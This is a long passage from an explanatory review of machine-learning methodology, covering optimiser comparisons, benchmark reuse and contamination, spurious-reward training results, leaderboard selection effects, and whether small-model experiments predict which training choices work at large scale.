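Critics of choosing methods by measured outcomes can fairly say that it misled the field. Several teams published twofold speedups over the same weak baseline, and others published gains in mathematics that disappeared when retested. Rewarding the best score encourages this, because a researcher who spends another month tuning the AdamW baseline only makes the new method look worse.

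A defender of choosing methods by measured outcomes can reply that better measurement exposed these mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's learning rate was too low without needing a theory of AdamW, and Hochlehnert and colleagues mostly repeated the tests. The developers with the most to lose from a wrong choice of optimiser had largely stayed with AdamW. Some gains also remained under strict conditions, including Distributed Shampoo's in the competition and Muon's for a given amount of data.

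The defender has the better explanation of the weak baselines and the lucky scores, but a weaker explanation of the dispute about large models. More measurement showed that Muon's lead was shrinking, but not whether Muon itself or its settings were the cause. The best clue came from people who could explain how weight decay and the learning rate should change with model size. Good measurement also takes a lot of computing. The first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, and most published comparisons use far less. A developer who picks a method from the literature should therefore expect its gain to shrink, at least until someone else has tuned the baseline equally well.

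New experiments could settle narrower disputes, such as why MARS did well in one study and not in the other. Researchers could run MARS against Muon, SOAP and AdamW with both small and large batches, searching the full range of learning rates each time. Batch size would explain the disagreement if MARS beat Muon only at some sizes, and tuning would explain it if MARS lost at every size after the wider search. The same trial should include AdEMAMix.

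The two teams could test Muon on large models by writing down their forecasts and their rules for choosing settings, then training models with 7 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. The fitted curves predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW, while a constant 1.4-fold speedup would lower the loss by about 0.05. The gap between these predictions is several times the usual variation between seeds, so a few runs of each optimiser might be enough to tell which is closer.

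An audit would help settle the broader disagreement. Outsiders could draw a random sample of published gains, tune the new method and the baseline equally, rerun both on new seeds, and count how many gains hold up. They should report results separately for papers that had already tuned their baselines well. If most of the gains in those papers held up, the problem would be careless measurement. If many of them failed too, developers would have good reason to want more than a score before adopting a method. Reruns can't show whether the score was a good proxy for what developers want, so that part of the disagreement would remain open.

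## Can a benchmark still be trusted after repeated use?

New seeds can confirm that one method beats another on a particular test set, but they can't show whether the test set is still a fair sample. Developers have reused the best-known test sets for years, and a method that won partly by luck on those examples becomes the starting point for the next one. This reuse mostly didn't ruin the older image benchmarks, though in theory it should have. The problem is worse for language models, because their training data may contain the test.

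### Why reuse should mislead

Suppose a developer scores k methods on a test set of n examples. If the developer fixed all k methods before seeing any score, then up to constants the largest error in any of the scores is about

√(log k / n)

If the developer chooses each method in the light of earlier scores, the error can reach

√(k/n)

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give both formulas in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, the first gives √(6.9/10,000), or about 2.6 percentage points, and the second gives √(1,000/10,000), or about 32 points. Trying a million fixed methods instead of a thousand would raise the first figure to only 3.7 points.

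Using test scores to build a new program can overstate accuracy much more than using them to pick the best existing one. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Each program's true accuracy is 50%, but the luckiest will score about 51.6%, so a developer who publishes that score overstates the program's accuracy by 1.6 points. The developer could instead reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and let all 1,000 vote on each question. Each voter would then agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and combining the votes would increase that advantage. The combined program would score about 60% on this test but still get 50% on any other.

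The developer in this example never saw the answer key. Therefore, keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, the false improvement that comes from choosing methods by earlier scores on the same data.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In 2018 and 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had happened. They collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and rescored existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

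Slight differences that made the new images harder for every model are a more likely explanation for the drop than overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have dropped the most, because their developers had had the longest time to learn from the old test sets. But the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, offers a larger sample. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while a contest is running, and the organisers use another part for the final result. A study of more than a hundred contests found little sign of severe overfitting, according to Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

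Mania and colleagues attribute the result to similarity among the models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 were right about 27.8% of the images and all were wrong about 4.7%. When two models succeed and fail on the same images, an unusually easy test set raises both scores, so luck has little influence on which model ranks first. In the coin-flipping example, by contrast, the 1,000 programs guessed independently.

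This is convincing for methods fixed in advance, where the calculation shows that a test set of ImageNet's size can support at least four times as many models as the standard formula allows. For methods chosen adaptively, the proof also requires a hard-to-check assumption about all the models a developer might have gone on to try.

Blum and Hardt had offered another explanation in 2015, which was that researchers respond mostly to clear new records. They therefore learn nothing exploitable about the test set from most submissions. A leaderboard can enforce this by announcing a score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. The test set then has to grow only in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it would if researchers did not adapt their submissions to earlier scores.

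### Tuning directly on the test set

The standard textbook rule is never to choose hyperparameters by their test scores. Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of breaking this rule. They used two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight models on each. For every model, they trained 30 versions with randomly chosen hyperparameters, then picked the best version twice, once by validation score and once by test score. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits, training 36,000 versions in all. The table shows three of the benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a simplified version of digit recognition), CIFAR-10, and MRPC, in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

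| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set (points, range over eight models) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Runs with no gain at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The gains were real but mostly smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In many runs the same settings scored best on both sets of data, so the forbidden method gave no gain. The ranking of the eight models did not change on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

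Tuning on the test set gives a fair comparison only if every team does it. On MRPC, DeBERTa averaged 86.23% and RoBERTa 85.96% when both were tuned on validation data. RoBERTa tuned on the test set averaged 87.13%, which would have put it ahead of DeBERTa tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test-set tuning openly, which would let readers spot such mismatches. They also suggest that the practice should become normal, but their evidence doesn't support going that far. Each of their searches tried 30 random settings. In theory, the large error comes from using each score to decide what to try next, which random search never does. They acknowledge both limits, and also that one search can't show what accumulates when many groups use the same test set for years.

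### Leaderboards with many scores

ImageNet has one main score, while leaderboards for language models often report results on five or ten tasks, which readers weight differently. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation. Few submissions set a record in a single ranking, but when there are many possible weightings, a model that is mediocre overall can be the best under one of them, so many more submissions give submitters useful information.

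For a fixed number of tasks, the test set still needs to grow only in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. But if readers may combine the tasks in any way, the required size grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Once the number of tasks is proportional to log k, the test set has to grow in proportion to √k, even if the organisers release scores in the best possible way. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

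They also attacked saved copies of four real leaderboards. They took two existing language models that were good at different questions and built thousands of routers, programs that decide at random which of the two models answers each question. They submitted all the routers, used the leaderboard's feedback to select the best ones, and combined those by majority vote into a final router, much as in the coin-flipping example. In one version of the attack, the leaderboard announced only new records for the total score. In the other, it also showed a router's task scores, unless a single earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The table shows how often the final router came first on the leaderboard but not on held-out questions.

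| Leaderboard | False wins, total score only | False wins, task scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, counting only improvements of more than half a point reduced false wins to 8.4% with total scores and 66.8% with task scores. But a larger margin also hides some real improvements.

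These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, so they show that the weakness exists but not that ordinary developers run into it. Allouah and Duchi leave that question open. Answering it would require recording which comparisons guided each new model and then checking the resulting gains on fresh questions.

### When the training data contain the test

All of this assumes that information about the test reaches a model only through scores. If a language model was trained on much of the public web, its training data may include the test questions and answers, which is called contamination. Contamination can raise scores far more than tuning on the test does. When Fregonara and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models directly on the test images as a check, every model scored 100%, while tuning on those images had added less than 0.2 points.

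In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by giving each model the opening of a test problem and asking it to continue. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and answered it correctly.

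When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Both scored zero on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released later, which rules out the possibility that Qwen is merely good at guessing how math problems end.

Contamination can distort comparisons between training methods as well as between models. When two optimisers train models on the same leaked questions, one model may memorise them better. Wang and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over Adam is in learning rare facts, and a leaked test question is a rare fact. Muon could therefore gain more from contamination than AdamW would, though none of these studies tested that.

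### Random rewards that raised the score

The most disputed example comes from reinforcement learning for mathematics. In the usual method, called GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model then becomes more likely to produce the answers with a positive advantage, where

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

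In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with useless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for incorrect answers, and 13.8 with rewards for any answer in the right format. Correct rewards brought 29.1 points, according to the 2026 conference version. A developer who tested only the correct rewards would have credited them with the whole gain, although random rewards produced almost three quarters as much.

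Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME'25 test.

Part of the gain may come from a poor starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a training method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. A follow-up by the Shao team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found an irrelevant prompt that raised the same Qwen model's score by 19.4% over its default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much lower with the standard chat format than without it, and that training mostly recovered the loss. A weak baseline can explain much of the gain from both correct and random rewards. It explains less well why Llama got worse, and researchers have proposed three other explanations.

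Clipping in GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a token, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, while a token at 0.5 cannot go above 0.6. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens. Shao and colleagues argued that this strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen, for example, often reasons by writing code, and its answers tend to be correct when it does.

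In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the clipping limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved with random rewards, and it sometimes got worse when they restored the limit. In their runs the limit affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger. This is strong evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the gain, at least with their prompt and settings.

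Wu and colleagues argued that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it memorised from contaminated training data. If so, the gains should disappear on new problems. To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which could not have been in the training data. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, its training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with reversed rewards, its performance collapsed. However, the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it carried more information than the usual 1 or 0, which weakens the comparison.

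Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen. They built a detector for internal signals that accompany memorisation and damped the units involved whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had solved only after training with spurious rewards, and on none of 100 LiveMathBench problems. This difference supports the contamination explanation. But damping made the model fail on only 19 of the 128 problems, so either the memorised answers are also stored elsewhere or many of the gains have another cause.

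**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues think random rewards do less harm to a model that already gets most answers right. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, they define the damage as the push towards correct answers that the model loses because the rewards are random. On average this equals

c(G − c)/G

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The prediction did well in one test. A Llama model trained on a stronger model's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, while a smaller, weaker Qwen model did not make similar gains.

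The formula can explain why a strong model suffers less, but not why it improves. The average damage is exactly as large as the push that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards give no push towards correct answers on average. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 correct answers as for 14, which implies that a very weak model should be nearly as safe as a strong one. Chen and colleagues report MATH-500 contamination in both the model that the experiment's Llama version started from and the model that taught it. The Llama version's success therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, although the weaker Qwen's failure suggests that memorisation isn't enough.

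### The dispute in late 2026

In autumn 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues reported gains from random rewards on newly generated problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used two saved versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and the other from shortly after it began training on more specialised data. They trained each version 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both.

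| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier version (points) | Average gain, later version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Leaked answers can't explain gains on new problems. The number of correct answers in each group also can't explain why the later version gained more, since both versions learned from the same groups of answers. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it wasn't using, and that almost any training on mathematics prompts could bring them out. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it.

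The averages deserve more attention than the best runs. The later OLMo version's highest score was 80%, up from 13.5%, but its average gain over the 16 runs was only 4.5 points when it reached that score. A developer who ran the experiment once would probably have seen little improvement.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies published up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. That is fair, but the explanations are no longer equally plausible. Contamination very probably contributes to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but the OLMo results show that it can't be the only cause of such gains. The clipping explanation has the weakest support. The idea of unused ability fits the most results, partly because it is vague. To make it testable, its supporters would have to identify such an ability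 before training and predict which models will gain.

OLMo would suit a more decisive experiment because its training data are public, so researchers can check which test problems they contain. They could train it with random rewards on problems that are in the data and problems that are not, with and without clipping, starting from the best prompt they can find, and report the average over many seeds. If the gain on problems outside the data disappeared with the better prompt, a low starting score would explain it. If the gain remained, neither a bad prompt nor memorisation could account for it.

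Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. Even when the rewards in those studies weren't random, the gains may have come from Qwen, so a developer should compare any new reward scheme with random rewards before paying to collect better rewards.

### Publishing only the best attempt

A leaderboard can also mislead when developers choose which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model there and reveal only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

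If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, that they invite every developer to test more models, and that the paper's simulations and some of its figures were wrong.

If the published score comes from new votes, the operators' rule removes the lucky 20 points for the same reason that rerunning a winning method on new seeds does, but the company still benefits from having seen 27 sets of results. From that feedback, it can learn what Arena voters like, such as longer or friendlier answers, and achieve a real improvement in its score without making the model better at anything else. Equal access to testing would make the contest fairer between companies, but it would also encourage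 all of them to do this.

### Checking whether a ranking has survived

In the cases where rankings held up, the models were similar, everyone had about the same access to the test, people mostly paid attention to one score, and the training data didn't include the answers. Today's language-model benchmarks often violate at least two of these conditions, so ImageNet's good record is weak evidence that their rankings will hold up.

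The most direct check is still the one Recht and colleagues used, which is to collect new questions in the same way as the old ones, after the models' training data were gathered, and score the old models again. If every score falls by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder and the ranking is sound. If scores fall most for the newest methods, or fall more for models that can complete the old questions from memory, the old ranking had stopped measuring what it was meant to.

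The new test has to be large enough to detect the change. Fregonara and colleagues rescored their CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images and found no clear difference between the two ways of tuning. But at 94% accuracy, a score on 2,000 images has a standard error of about half a point, several times the gap they were looking for. Comparing two models image by image reduces the noise, because similar models make mostly the same mistakes. But if only one of the two is right on 3% of the images, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing on 2,000 new images is therefore enough to reveal that a 2-point lead is false, but not a 0.1-point lead.

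## Do small experiments predict what works in large models?

Developers of very large models have to choose a training method before they can test the finished model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) note in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can usually afford to train a model of that size only once. Developers therefore choose the data, architecture and optimiser by experimenting on smaller models, and they never find out how the rejected options would have done at full size.

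Small models need far less computing to train, but this is useful only if they point to the right choice for large models. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations for N weights and D tokens, and developers usually increase the data in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with the square of the size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Small-Scale Experiments* to calculate that one run with 1 billion weights takes as much computing as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

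### Choosing training data with small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small experiments predict which training data works best in large models. They used 25 corpora (collections of text) that differed in their sources and in how strictly duplicates and poor-quality pages were removed. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds. They judged which corpora were best by the largest models' average scores on ten multiple-choice tests.

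Their measure of success, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Corpus | Score at 150 million weights | Score at 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 51 |
| B | 34 | 52 |
| C | 33 | 47 |
| D | 30 | 45 |

Four corpora make six pairs. The small models order five of them correctly and reverse only A and B, so the decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The mistake changes which corpus ranks first, so a developer who picks A loses 1 point. If the small models had reversed C and D instead, the decision accuracy would be the same, but the developer would have picked the best corpus.

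In the real experiment, the scores of models with 150 million weights put about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora in the correct order, using about 2% of the compute of the largest models. Some of the 60 or so mistakes may be near-ties. For some corpora, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so those averages can't reliably order two corpora that are 1 point apart, even for the largest models.

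Some tests needed much less compute than others. Tiny models were informative about ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, required nearly full-sized ones. Small models solve almost nothing on programming tests, so their scores provide little information about the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests but did not improve on two mathematics tests.

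Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each corpus's results at several sizes and extending it to 1 billion weights. None of these led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising because fitted curves can cross, which lets them predict changes in order that a single-size ranking can't. The curves often crossed, but they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

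The ranking of two training choices does reverse in some cases as models grow, even over a small range of sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited dataset. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in models with 35 million weights. In models with 80 million, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139, a large gap. This may be because larger models memorise repeated text sooner.

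### When a slightly different learning rate reverses the result

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of the same size with the same settings on every corpus, but the best settings can differ between corpora, as they can between optimisers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained models with 125 million weights on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM produced the better model at one learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

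They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, one step lowers the validation loss by about

ηs − ½η²h

Here s is large if following the gradient from the training data also reduces the validation loss, and h measures how sharply the validation loss curves upwards along the step. The table uses invented values for two corpora.

| Corpus | s | h | Improvement at η = 0.01 | Improvement at η = 0.1 |
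|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 4 | 0.0098 | 0.080 |
| Q | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.085 |

P does better at the low learning rate because its gradient points in a better direction, but Q does better at the high rate because P's step overshoots more. When the learning rate η is tiny, the η² term is negligible, so the ranking depends only on s.

The remedy is therefore to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but they only need to rank the corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this on 23 corpora, with target models of up to 1 billion weights tuned separately for each corpus. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small models. If the scores roughly follow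 a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that the small models order about 78% and 88% of pairs of corpora correctly. A developer who relied on the usual rate could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary, about five times the reduction from a 1.4-fold optimiser speedup.

There are two reasons for caution. First, at a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar each corpus is to the validation text. Ten of the 23 corpora were mixtures from a collection called the Pile, which also supplied the validation text, so the experiment may have favored tiny learning rates, although the rankings also improved on most of the other benchmarks. Second, the team proved that a small enough learning rate very probably preserves the order of two datasets, but only for wide random-feature models. These models train only their last layer and, like "lazy" networks, learn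 no new features.

### Getting more information from tiny models

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well small models predicted each token in worked solutions written by a much stronger model, instead of scoring the small models on benchmarks. A benchmark records only whether an answer is right, and a model with 4 million weights gets most hard questions wrong whatever its training data.

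The best metric was the share of tokens in the solution that were among the small model's five most likely guesses, with more weight on common tokens. It ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the compute used to train a target model. Ranking by benchmark scores required about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

Some of that success may be luck, because Patel and colleagues computed 80 metrics and picked the best one after seeing the results. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning tests, gives an idea of how much this matters. The best single metric had a rank correlation of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it using other tests and only some of the models. A combination of metrics, also fitted on other tests, reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary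 loss on web text. But the best metric varied by use, so a developer with a new kind of task would have to search again.

### Extending a curve

A ranking doesn't show how good the large model will be. For that, researchers fit a scaling law such as

L(C) = A/Cᵃ + E

where L is the loss and C is the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the loss above the floor, and the exponent a sets how quickly that excess falls. To extrapolate, the researcher estimates the three constants from small runs and puts in a larger C.

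This example assumes a floor of 1.8 and a loss of 2.8 in the smallest trial. The exponent is 0.178, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. The last column shows the result if the researcher leaves out E and fits the first two rows.

| Compute (smallest trial = 1) | Loss | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
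| 10 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 1.91 |

Both curves fit the two trials perfectly, but at 1,000 times the compute the one without a floor predicts a loss 0.18 too low. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a real case from the Pythia models, where a law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low at 12 billion weights. Adding the floor cut the average error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 6% for one set of models and from 22% to 10% for another.

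The accuracy of predictions also depends on the rest of the formula. *Skaling* (2026) describes fitting several formulas to runs that used less compute and testing them on 112 runs that used more. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which has separate terms for model size and data, had an average error of 3.5% on runs where the balance between the two was close to optimal. A different formula had an average error of 0.6% over all the runs.

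Forecasts from small models can be very accurate when the training recipe is consistent. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of open language models, the largest of which has 25 billion weights. Before training that model, the developers registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and used 300 times less compute than the training run. The method has also worked in particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models and predicted the losses of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times the compute, to within 0.7%.

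Choosing between two methods takes more precision than forecasting the loss of one. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in the exponent would change the forecast at 1,000 times the compute by 0.02, or 1% of the loss. A method that trains 1.4 times as fast would lower the loss there by only 0.017, so a forecast accurate to within 1% could still favour the wrong method. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the uncertainty grows as the forecast extends further beyond the trials, and that having to estimate the floor increases it.

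Lourie, Cho and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it. "Pre-norm" puts them before each attention or feed-forward step, and "post-norm" puts them after. Pre-norm was better over the sizes they trained. The fitted curves implied that post-norm would eventually become better if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would remain better if they shared one. They sensibly chose pre-norm because it was better at sizes close to those they trained and easier to tune, but the extrapolation hadn't established which design would be better in much larger models.

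Loss is also only a proxy for ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from loss and found that a simple trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

### Two laws with different advice

The best-known failure of small-scale experiments concerns how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best model size grows as C⁰·⁷³ and the best amount of data as C⁰·²⁷. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as roughly C⁰·⁵. The difference is large for a developer with 1,000 times more compute:

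| Source of the advice | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32-fold | 32-fold |

OpenAI and other developers had followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own law by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on more than four times as much text, or 20 tokens per weight. It scored higher than Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

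Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 team had gone wrong by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the 2020 set-up and correcting it one step at a time. The scaling exponent measures how fast the best model size grows with compute.

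| Set-up (each row keeps the corrections above it) | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Tune the optimiser's settings for each model size | 0.497 |

The first correction matters because the last layer takes up a much larger share of the compute in a small model than in a large one. The 2020 warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of the entire run for the smallest models. The fixed batch size gave those models only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the last row of the table uses no decay. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the balance but mostly wrong about why the earlier result differed.

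Pearce and Song attributed more of the gap to how the weights were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up much of a small model. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 with all the weights counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. The two explanations start from different figures for Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, which was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it. How much of the gap each of Porian and colleagues' corrections explains may also depend on the order in which they made them, because one correction can change the effect of another.

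All these errors affected small models more than large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. An error of the same proportion at every size would only have moved the line up or down. With the wrong slope, predictions get worse the further a researcher extends the line. The problem was not visible in the quality of the fit. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the misleading line explained 99.9% of the variation in its own data points.

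Poor tuning can cause the same kind of tilt. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried random settings and found that 7.9% of them came close to the best loss in models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. They could see no scaling law with four tries per size but got an accurate one with 256.

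Even the corrected law does not give one ratio of tokens to weights for every project. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other teams have confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, but one found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per weight.

### Rankings, laws and mechanisms

A ranking of methods on small models is the easiest result to get, and it is right often enough to eliminate weak options. Some methods change places at larger sizes, however, and researchers can't tell from the ranking alone when that will happen. A scaling law fitted to results at several sizes can predict these reversals and the size of a gain. Researchers can test the law by fitting it without the largest trials and then predicting their results. But this test covers only the sizes tried, and predictions for larger models can still fail if the formula is wrong or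 if a setting suits one size better than another.

Researchers who understand the mechanism can identify that setting in advance. If they know why the 2020 warm-up caused trouble, they can predict that it will distort any run that isn't much longer than the warm-up, and that the harm will fade in larger models. Porian and colleagues did find that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser lowered the loss a lot in small models but only slightly in large ones. Similar explanations also suggested why Muon's speedup shrank and how to set the learning rate for a wider model.

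Better measurements corrected the advice two years before researchers correctly explained the Kaplan–Chinchilla gap. Developers could act on Hoffmann and colleagues' result even though the reason they gave was mostly wrong, which is a strong argument for measured selection. But the correction took more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion weights, and came after several companies had trained very large models on too little data. Understanding the warm-up problem in 2020 would have required only small models and could have prevented some of that waste.

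### The missing tests at full size

The direct tests of whether rankings carry over stop at about 1 billion weights. DataDecide's largest runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations each. Delphi's largest run used about 140 times as many, and Chinchilla's about 840 times as many. These two runs show that forecasts can succeed at greater sizes, but Delphi tested one recipe and Chinchilla was a single model compared with existing ones. Neither project trained a range of rival methods at full size, so their results don't show whether the 80% figure would rise or fall in larger models.

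The existing tests also leave out much of what developers now want from a model. DataDecide uses multiple-choice questions that suit small models, and Patel and colleagues have not tried their metrics on long agentic tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because models with the same loss can have different abilities if they were trained on different data.

A developer preparing a very large run could fill part of this gap by first testing candidate methods on models one tenth the size. With data reduced in proportion, each of these models takes about 1% of the large run's compute, so training five methods with three seeds each would take about 15%. Before training them, the developer could rank the same methods on models one hundredth the size and write down the gaps it expects at one tenth. If other developers published similar results, anyone could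 calculate decision accuracy at sizes much closer to the frontier, though the last tenfold increase in size would remain untested.

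## Methods that worked while their explanations failed

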